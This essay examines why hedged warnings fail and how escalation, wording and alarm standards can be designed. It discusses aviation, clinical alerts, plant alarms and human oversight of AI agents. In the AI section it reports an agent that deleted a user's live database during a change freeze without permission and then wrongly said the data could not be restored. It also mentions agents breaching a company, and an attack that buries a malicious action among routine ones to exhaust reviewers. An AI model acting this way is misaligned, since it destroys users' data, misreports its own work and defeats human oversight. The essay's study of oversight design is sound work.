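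The aircraft gave an explicit warning. A synthetic voice repeated the word "stall", together with a loud chirping sound, at one point for 54 seconds without a break. The BEA found that neither pilot mentioned the warning and that the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The investigators could not establish what the pilots thought but gave several possible reasons. The crew had rarely heard the warning in training. It had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots may have dismissed it as false. No separate visual signal confirmed it, and other cockpit cues could have suggested that the aircraft was flying too fast instead of too slowly. The display that guides the pilot's control inputs also reappeared at times and may have encouraged him to keep the nose up.

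The voice warning also stopped during the worst part of the stall, because its software treated readings as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Anyone using the sound as a guide would have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the problem.

"Stall" states the condition plainly but, unlike "level off", doesn't specify an action. This is normally harmless because pilots learn the response early in their training. But a plain warning helps only if the listener takes it in and believes it, and if it starts and stops when it should. The crew responded so badly that adding "may" to the warning would probably not have made their response worse.

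### What clinicians do with computer alerts

Hospitals and clinics produce far more data on ignored warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that the dose is too high or that it interacts with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, usually with a click. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

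Doctors can override many alerts without misjudging the danger. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts. Many allergy alerts presumably concerned reactions that the doctor already knew to be mild or out of date.

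Clinicians had overridden both types at nearly the same rate, 78% for the kidney alerts and 77% for the allergy alerts, but they were mostly right to dismiss one type and mostly wrong to dismiss the other. A manager who saw only the override rates would have wrongly concluded that the two types were equally useless.

Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. Wong and colleagues (2018) studied 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. By these figures, less than a fifth of the overrides were inappropriate, but they preceded more than half of the actual or potential harm.

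In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to test two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. Clinicians might become habituated to an alert over time, or they might be so overloaded with alerts that contain nothing new that they can't pick out the useful ones.

The evidence favoured overload over habituation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during the same visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, as it would have if they were becoming habituated to it. If the 30% drop compounds, a reminder that appears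 with three others has about a third of the chance of being accepted that it would have alone (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

The clinicians might have responded less for reasons other than the number of reminders. Patients who set off many reminders often have many problems, and the doctor may run out of time. The result still matters for hedged warnings, because uncertainty about a problem is a reason for a system to raise it again at every visit. Each repetition may be accurate, but in this study repetition itself was associated with a lower response.

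Override logs don't show how clinicians understood the wording of an alert. A doctor who read "consider reducing the dose", thought about it and disagreed is recorded the same way as one who read only the heading. The published override rates also don't separate alerts that say "consider" from alerts that say "do not give". A hospital could compare the two wordings by randomly assigning them to the same alert and having pharmacists judge each override.

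### Hedges in radiology reports

Radiologists' reports resemble hedged warnings more closely, though a person usually writes them. A radiologist examines a scan and describes it to another doctor, who decides on the treatment, often without speaking to the radiologist. The reports often contain phrases such as "suspicious for", "may represent" and "cannot exclude".

In *Is terminology used effectively to convey diagnostic certainty in radiology reports?* (2003), Khorasani and colleagues surveyed radiologists and other doctors about phrases used to convey diagnostic certainty. The doctors agreed poorly on how much certainty many of the phrases express. The results for the climate panel's phrases were similar, but the readers in this survey were professionals who used the words at work.

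The phrase "cannot exclude a tumour" shows why the disagreement matters. It is true of almost any scan, so a radiologist might write it as a routine precaution or because a particular shadow looks worrying. A doctor who takes it as routine will do nothing, while one who takes it as a sign of worry will order a biopsy. Both readings are defensible, and the phrase doesn't indicate how soon a biopsy should happen.

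Surveys of this kind measure certainty and show almost nothing about when doctors act. They also present phrases in isolation, whereas a doctor reading a real report knows the patient and perhaps the radiologist's habits. A better record would link each hedged report to how soon the doctor acted and what the patient turned out to have.

### Why a collection of failures can mislead

Accident files, like the cockpit transcripts, can't show how often a kind of warning fails, and they can make the safer kind look worse. Suppose a control room receives 10,000 hedged warnings and 1,000 plain ones, and operators mishandle 1% of the hedged warnings and 2% of the plain ones. The accident files will contain 100 failures involving hedged warnings and 20 involving plain ones. An investigator who reads only the files may blame the hedges, although the plain warnings failed twice as often.

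Radar data and override logs avoid this error because they include the successes, but they usually don't record the reason for each response. The radar study can show that an aircraft kept climbing, but not whether the pilot misheard the command, saw the other aircraft, or was waiting to reach the assigned altitude. The Air France recording preserves what the crew said during the emergency, but even with it, the investigators could only list possible reasons for the crew's response.

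Records of warnings also leave out the warnings that a system never gave. The fuel advisory on Air Transat Flight 236 is known only because the aircraft ran out of fuel and investigators looked for earlier signs. If a crew notices a leak in time without help from the display, probably nobody will record that the display gave no warning.

### Warnings before AI agents cause harm

AI agents can leave unusually complete logs, including every command they run and every message they write. But a log can contain many sentences that look like warnings but never reached a person, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent warned anyone before it did damage. For example, an agent might write "this may be outside the permitted folder" in its working notes and carry on. If nobody received that note, it isn't a case of someone misreading a hedged warning.

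In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent made by Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes, without first asking permission. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, which was wrong. Lemkin therefore had no warning to misread before the deletion, and the misleading message he received afterwards was too definite.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated, as did METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. We can't tell from the breach alone whether an agent or a monitoring program gave no warning beforehand, gave one that nobody opened, or gave one that someone read and judged to be minor. Only the last would be evidence that an overseer misread a warning's urgency, and establishing it would require the text of the message, the time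 it arrived and the recipient's response.

Investigators who do find such a message can run a test that is rarely possible after an aircraft crash. They can show new reviewers the log up to and including the warning, without telling them what happened next. Some reviewers would see the original wording, and others would see a version that names the danger and the time left. If far more reviewers stop the agent after reading the plainer version, the original wording probably contributed to the failure. The test would also need to include harmless logs, because reviewers who expect a disaster in every log will stop the agent every time.

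## How escalation can be designed to prevent misreading

A designer who finds that operators misread a warning can reword it, change who receives it, and decide what the system does if nobody responds. Few experiments have tested these measures on hedged warnings from machines. Most of the support for them comes from related research and from standards based on long industrial experience.

### Separating confidence, severity, time and action

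The operator had to guess whether "may", "slightly" and "might be worth a look" in the original pump message expressed doubt, a minor problem or politeness. The most direct remedy is to state confidence, severity, time left and action separately. The table does this for the two situations the message could have described, assuming the plant also has a standby pump, pump 1.

| | Faulty sensor | Failing seal |
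|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 95% chance that pressure sensor A is faulty | 40% chance of seal failure |
| Severity | No effect on cooling | Failure would cut off cooling |
| Time left | Until the next service | Within 20 minutes |
| Action | Replace sensor A at the next service | Switch to pump 1 now |

The warning about the seal then becomes:

> PUMP 2: 40% chance of seal failure within 20 minutes. Failure would cut off cooling. Switch to pump 1 now.

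The rewritten message keeps the system's doubt about whether the seal will fail, but the doubt no longer weakens the instruction. If a failure costs $200,000 and switching pumps costs $2,000, switching is worth it whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. At 40%, the expected loss from not switching is $80,000, so the system can be sure that the operator should switch even though the seal is more likely to hold than fail.

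The best evidence that warnings should name the action is the change in the TCAS instruction from "adjust vertical speed" to "level off", although this change also simplified the manoeuvre. The case for stating the deadline relies more on reasoning than on evidence, because a missing deadline is harder to work out than the missing locations in the drone study.

The FAA recommends short spoken warnings, phrased so that a missed word doesn't change the meaning. For example, it advises against starting with "don't", because a pilot who misses that word hears the opposite instruction. "Keep pump 2 off" avoids this problem with "Don't restart pump 2".

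A plain instruction can also be wrong. If pump 1 has been taken apart, "Switch to pump 1" wastes time the operator needed to find another solution. Giving the reason with the instruction helps, because an operator who knows that the cooling is at risk can look for another way to protect it.

### A small vocabulary with defined levels

With a short, published list of warning levels, an overseer knows which stronger warning the system could have given. The list works only if designers keep the meaning of each level clear. US rules limit the use of red, amber and yellow in the cockpit for anything other than alerts, and the FAA explains that crews could otherwise become desensitised to the colours. The FAA also recommends using fewer than ten distinct alarm tones and, where practical, the same words in speech as on the display.

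A fault's alert level can change with the situation. The FAA notes that some alerts may need a higher level in certain phases of flight. Designers could extend this to combinations of symptoms. For example, a fuel imbalance might normally be an advisory but become a warning if the total fuel is also falling faster than the engines can burn it. That rule might have helped the crew of Air Transat Flight 236, though it would need testing for false alarms.

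Basing levels on urgency doesn't settle how to handle doubtful evidence of a grave danger. One solution is to use the level to show how soon someone must respond and to state the probability of the danger as a number. The seal warning would then have the highest level and include "40%" in its text. Six in ten such warnings would still not be followed by a failure. Stating the probability might keep operators from counting these as errors, as "possibly" seems to have done for likelihood alarms. But operators who could not check those alarms also ignored most of the hedged ones.

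### Numbers beside words

A warning should give the probability as a number in the message, because few operators will look up what a phrase means during a fault. In Budescu's experiment on the IPCC's probability phrases, numbers in the sentence helped readers more than a list of definitions they had to click a button to see. The wording still matters because it directs attention toward the failure ("a 40% chance of failure") or away from it ("a 60% chance that the seal will hold").

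A made-up number is worse than "may" because it hides how little evidence the system has. Designers can normally check probabilities against records: about 40% of the warnings that gave a 40% chance of failure should have been followed by a failure. But this check doesn't work when operators act on the warnings and prevent the failures. If they switch pumps in time after each of 100 such warnings, no seal will fail, and the system will appear to have given 100 false alarms. Maintenance crews can reduce the problem by inspecting each seal they remove and recording whether it was close to failing. Showing operators those results could also prevent a cry-wolf effect, in which they stop trusting the warnings because earlier ones helped them avoid failures.

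Some systems have no sound basis for a probability. A language model's use of "probably" doesn't provide one, because such words track the model's confidence only loosely. These systems can give the evidence instead: "Both pressure sensors high. Seal could fail within 20 minutes. Switch to pump 1 now." The message is still hedged, but "could" applies only to the failure, and the operator knows what to do and when.

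### Acknowledgement and read-back

Many alarms continue until someone acknowledges them. The FAA recommends repeating the main warning sound until the crew acknowledges the condition or the condition ends, and describes pressing a lit switch as a common way to silence the sound. Pressing the switch shows that someone noticed the alarm, but not that they understood it. Some people will press it just to get enough quiet to think, so the FAA also recommends that crews be able to recall any message they have cleared if the fault is still there.

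In a read-back, the recipient repeats the important part of a message so that the sender can correct mistakes. The pump software could replace "Acknowledge" with a choice of replies, such as "Switching to pump 1", "Pump 1 unavailable" and "Checking the sensor first". The third would show that the operator suspects a false reading, and the software could respond that both sensors give the same reading and that the seal could fail at any moment.

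A read-back helps only if it covers the urgent part of the message. The Avianca first officer correctly read back the heading the tower gave him, but this did not confirm that the controllers had understood the fuel emergency.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes a related measure for people who supervise AI agents. At high-stakes moments, the software would ask them a question, such as what assumption their approval depends on. This is a position paper and does not test the measure on warnings. It also acknowledges early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. These questions take time, and operators who must answer one for each minor fault will soon choose replies without reading. It therefore makes sense to require read-back only at the highest level.

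### Strengthening and rerouting a warning

If the operator doesn't respond, the system can repeat the warning more forcefully and send it to someone else. The probability in the message helps to decide how long it should wait. Suppose that a seal that is still intact is equally likely to fail in each coming minute. A 40% chance of failure within 20 minutes then means that the chance of a failure within *t* minutes is

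1 − 0.6^(*t*/20).

This comes to about 2.5% in the first minute, so a minute's delay costs about $5,000 on average. "Within 20 minutes" does not give the operator 20 minutes to decide. The last column of the following plan uses the same formula.

| Time without action | Recipients | What the system does | Chance that the seal has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Control-room operator | Displays and speaks the warning, and asks for a reply | 0% |
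| 2 minutes | Operator and shift supervisor | Repeats the warning more loudly, and calls the supervisor's radio with the full text and "No action yet from control room" | 5% |
| 5 minutes | Operator, supervisor and duty engineer | Switches to pump 1 and reports the switch to all three | 12% |

The escalation timer should stop only when pump 1 is running. Clicking a button to acknowledge the warning shouldn't stop it, because an operator who replies "Switching to pump 1" may have to answer the telephone before making the switch. The supervisor should receive the original text rather than a summary, because a relayed message can lose its most urgent part. This happened to the Avianca crew's fuel warning when one controller passed it to another.

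An operator who knows that a fault warning will be rerouted to the supervisor may wait for the supervisor to decide. Both may also come to treat the first step of escalation as routine because real emergencies reach the second step. Repeating a warning can also hinder the response, and the FAA advises against repeating spoken warnings to crews in such cases.

A second recipient may also add less protection than a designer expects. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says planners usually assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care, this may fall to one in a hundred. If a supervisor also fails one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will fail one time in a hundred. But if half of the operator's failures come from a misleading message that would also mislead the supervisor,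 both will fail at least one time in twenty. Sending the warning to a second person therefore helps most when the first is absent or distracted, and does little to fix bad wording.

### A default safe action

In the last step of the plan, the system stops waiting and acts. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes British inspectors' rule of thumb for when an alarm alone isn't enough. An alarm that depends on a person can count as an ordinary "highly managed" alarm if the plant relies on it to cut the risk of a major accident by no more than a factor of ten. Beyond that, the sensor, alarm and operator together count as a safety system and fall under a separate standard.

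A default action has to be safe even when the warning is wrong, and the pump warning will be wrong more often than not. An unnecessary switch costs $2,000, but starting pump 1 could also injure a technician who is working on it, so the software has to check that nobody has locked the pump out for maintenance. Some dangers have no safe default. For example, an aircraft that is low on fuel can't stop and wait for the captain.

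Automation can also make the remaining human steps less reliable. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators lose skill and awareness as automation takes over more of their work, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. If pump 1 always starts by itself after five minutes, operators may stop practising the switch. They would then need drills with the automatic step turned off.

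### What the alarm standards require

The best-known guide for process plants is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, published by an association of companies that use engineering equipment and now in its fourth edition (2024). Its American counterpart is ISA-18.2, and the international standard IEC 62682 builds on ISA-18.2. HSE treats EEMUA 191 and the British edition of IEC 62682 as references for good practice, and notes that the latter requires plants to classify every alarm. Alarms that guard against a major accident need additional training, testing and documentation.

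HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to complete that response before the situation gets worse. A hedged warning such as "It might be worth a look" meets neither requirement. If the designer can't name a response, the message belongs in a log or a maintenance list, where nobody has to interrupt other work to read it.

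Much of the remaining guidance concerns how many alarms a person can handle. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that EEMUA 191 recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. An alarm flood is more alarms than an operator can manage, and IChemE, the institution for chemical engineers, gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example. It recommends prioritizing alarms by what would happen if the operator failed to respond in time, with about 5% at high priority, 15% at medium and 80% at low. Emerson, which makes control systems, lists the same mix as a typical target but allows about twice as many alarms per day.

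IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for medical equipment, sets an alarm's priority by how severe the harm could be and how quickly it could develop. Like the process guidance, it doesn't factor in how likely the problem is to be real, so the system has to state any uncertainty in the text of the message.

The FAA's certification rules require cockpit alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and "determine the appropriate actions, if any". An alert must also disappear when the condition ends. The rules don't prescribe any wording, but a message that leaves the crew unsure whether to act would be hard to reconcile with them.

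### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to interpret the system's outputs, watch for anomalies, avoid relying on the system too much, and intervene or override it. If competent overseers regularly misread a system's warning, that would be evidence that the system does not meet this requirement.

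The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, days before the original date of 2 August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements now apply in two stages:

- From 2 December 2027, they cover systems on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure.
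- From 2 August 2028, they cover AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a plant that installs AI monitoring in 2027 could run it for years without meeting Article 14. Stricter rules apply to systems for public authorities. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that organisations using high-risk systems must ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

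Article 14 sets no test for whether an overseer can interpret a warning. The detailed technical standards are late, which Legal 500 gives as one reason for the postponement. Until they are published, providers have to decide what counts as evidence that overseers can interpret their systems' warnings. A test with real operators would be more convincing than a manual that defines words such as "may".

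### If every warning is urgent

The main objection to all of these measures is that people stop responding when every warning is explicit and urgent, and experience in industry supports it. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes how designers add an alarm for each new point of possible failure, until the number of alarms itself causes failures. HSE notes that staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion there.

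Older figures from HPOG, a human-performance group in the oil and gas industry, show how far plants can drift from the guidance.

| | EEMUA recommendation | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Share at high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| High-priority alarms per day (calculated) | about 7 | 420 | 525 | 700 |

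An operator who receives seven high-priority alarms a day can give each one individual attention. With 420 a day, one arrives about every three and a half minutes, and the label no longer helps the operator choose between them.

A message can be explicit without being urgent. "Replace sensor A at the next service" is as clear as "Switch to pump 1 now", but the operator can safely leave it until later. Requiring designers to state how much time the operator has should reduce the number of urgent interruptions, because they will often find that there is no deadline. A hedged message is harder to postpone safely, since the operator has to investigate it to learn that it can wait.

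Clear wording doesn't prevent plants from having too many high-priority alarms. Each engineer has a reason to give a new alarm high priority, since nobody wants to explain after an accident why it was ranked low. Plants need someone who can refuse a high-priority ranking, and a limit on the number of high-priority alarms so that engineers have to compare one danger with another.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

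In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (June 2026) tries to calculate where extra escalation begins to do harm. The study concerns a guard, a program that checks each action an AI coding agent proposes and either allows it or sends it to a person for approval. Turan assembled 125 actions, deliberately including many hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the ambiguous ones. The guard escalated every action whose score reached a chosen threshold.

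Allowing an action that the guard should have stopped cost 50 points or 5, depending on its label, while needlessly escalating a safe action cost 1. With these costs and a reviewer who never made mistakes, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The probability that this reviewer judges an action correctly after *n* reviews is

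*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 actions, correct 60% of the time by the 45th, and correct only 20% of the time from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
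|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every request worked worse than escalating about two thirds of them, because harmless requests left reviewers with less attention for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. With a review capacity of 25 and a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious action among 50 routine ones got it approved 40% of the time. When the guard escalated only 26% of routine actions, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 of them.

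This study used no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the peak in safety follows from it. The simulated reviewer never takes a break or hands over to a colleague. The test of whether reviewers agree about risk used three personas played by a language model, and they agreed only moderately. The figures of 64% and 72% therefore can't be used to decide how much a real system should escalate. At the first two capacities, around half of the dangerous actions still got through at the "safest" rate.

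The mechanism is more believable than the numbers, because the real clinicians in Ancker's study also accepted fewer reminders when more appeared in one visit. Nobody has measured how quickly people tire of reviewing an agent's actions, or how much of their attention a break restores.

### Approval requests from AI agents

Agent platforms already rely heavily on escalation. Common software for building agents can pause an agent before a risky step so that a person can approve, edit or reject the step. Amazon's platform can also hand the step to the user, who may change the details before it goes ahead. Turan points out that developers still have to decide when to use these pauses.

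A pump keeps deteriorating while the operator considers a warning, but an agent waiting for approval does nothing. Leaving an approval request unanswered is therefore usually safe, and the danger is that someone approves it without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue, which sets in when users have to approve one step after another to keep the agent working.

The same separation of fields can make a careless approval less likely. Instead of "This command may delete files outside the project", the agent could display:

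> This command will delete 1,204 customer files. No backup found. Deletion is permanent. Recommended: reject.

Software can count the files and check for a backup before it interrupts anyone. If a backup exists or the files are temporary, it may not need to ask. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks like these, fixed limits on what an agent may do alone, and reviews of finished batches of work instead of every step. Batch review suits changes that people can undo, but it would have come too late to prevent the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database.

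They also recommend measures outside the interface, such as breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval. These require more staff and slow down review, but they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Anthropic's usage data suggest that oversight also changes with experience. Experienced users of its coding agent approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned where to look, or they may have noticed problems only after the agent had started.

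### Testing a message before deployment

A designer can't judge the pump message by reading it, because the designer already knows what it means. The FAA recommends that pilots with varied backgrounds and expertise evaluate cockpit alerts, singly and in combination, in a realistic cockpit and across the relevant phases of flight. A test of a written warning could follow the same approach:

1. Recruit trained operators from several shifts, including some who are new to the plant.
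2. Give them a real competing task, such as restarting another unit, that they can fail.
3. Mix grave and minor faults with false alarms, and randomly assign each operator to one version of the wording.
4. Record what they do and when, and only afterwards ask how likely, how serious and how urgent they thought the problem was.

The answers in the last step help identify the cause of an error. If an operator knew that the seal might fail within 20 minutes but thought the supervisor was dealing with it, the remedy is different than if the operator suspected the sensor was faulty.

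The test has to count unnecessary responses as well as missed faults. In the following invented results, each version appears with 200 serious faults and 800 situations that need no immediate action. Each missed serious fault adds 50 penalty points, and each unnecessary response adds 1.

| | Original hedged message | Separate fields | Every message marked urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave faults missed | 80 | 10 | 6 |
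| Needless responses | 160 | 200 | 720 |
| Total cost | 4,160 | 700 | 1,020 |

At these costs, the version with separate fields is better than the one that marks everything urgent, though a designer who counted only missed faults would choose the urgent version. Separate fields stay better unless a missed fault costs more than 130 times as much as a needless response. Even then, operators might tire of the urgent version during a whole shift, and its advantage might disappear. A half-hour session is too short to test for that, so at least part of the test should last as long as a normal shift and have a realistic number of alarms.

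It takes many trials to show that errors are rare. If operators handle *n* independent trials without a mistake, their true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Supporting the claim that they fail at most once in a hundred trials would therefore take about 300 error-free trials, and more if the same few people account for most of them.

After deployment, supervisors can continue the test by planting known faults and checking whether overseers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed faults to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees. Planted faults are also false alarms, so too many would teach operators to doubt real ones. In a control room, it is probably safer to run them as announced drills, even though operators who expect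 a drill will respond faster than they normally would.
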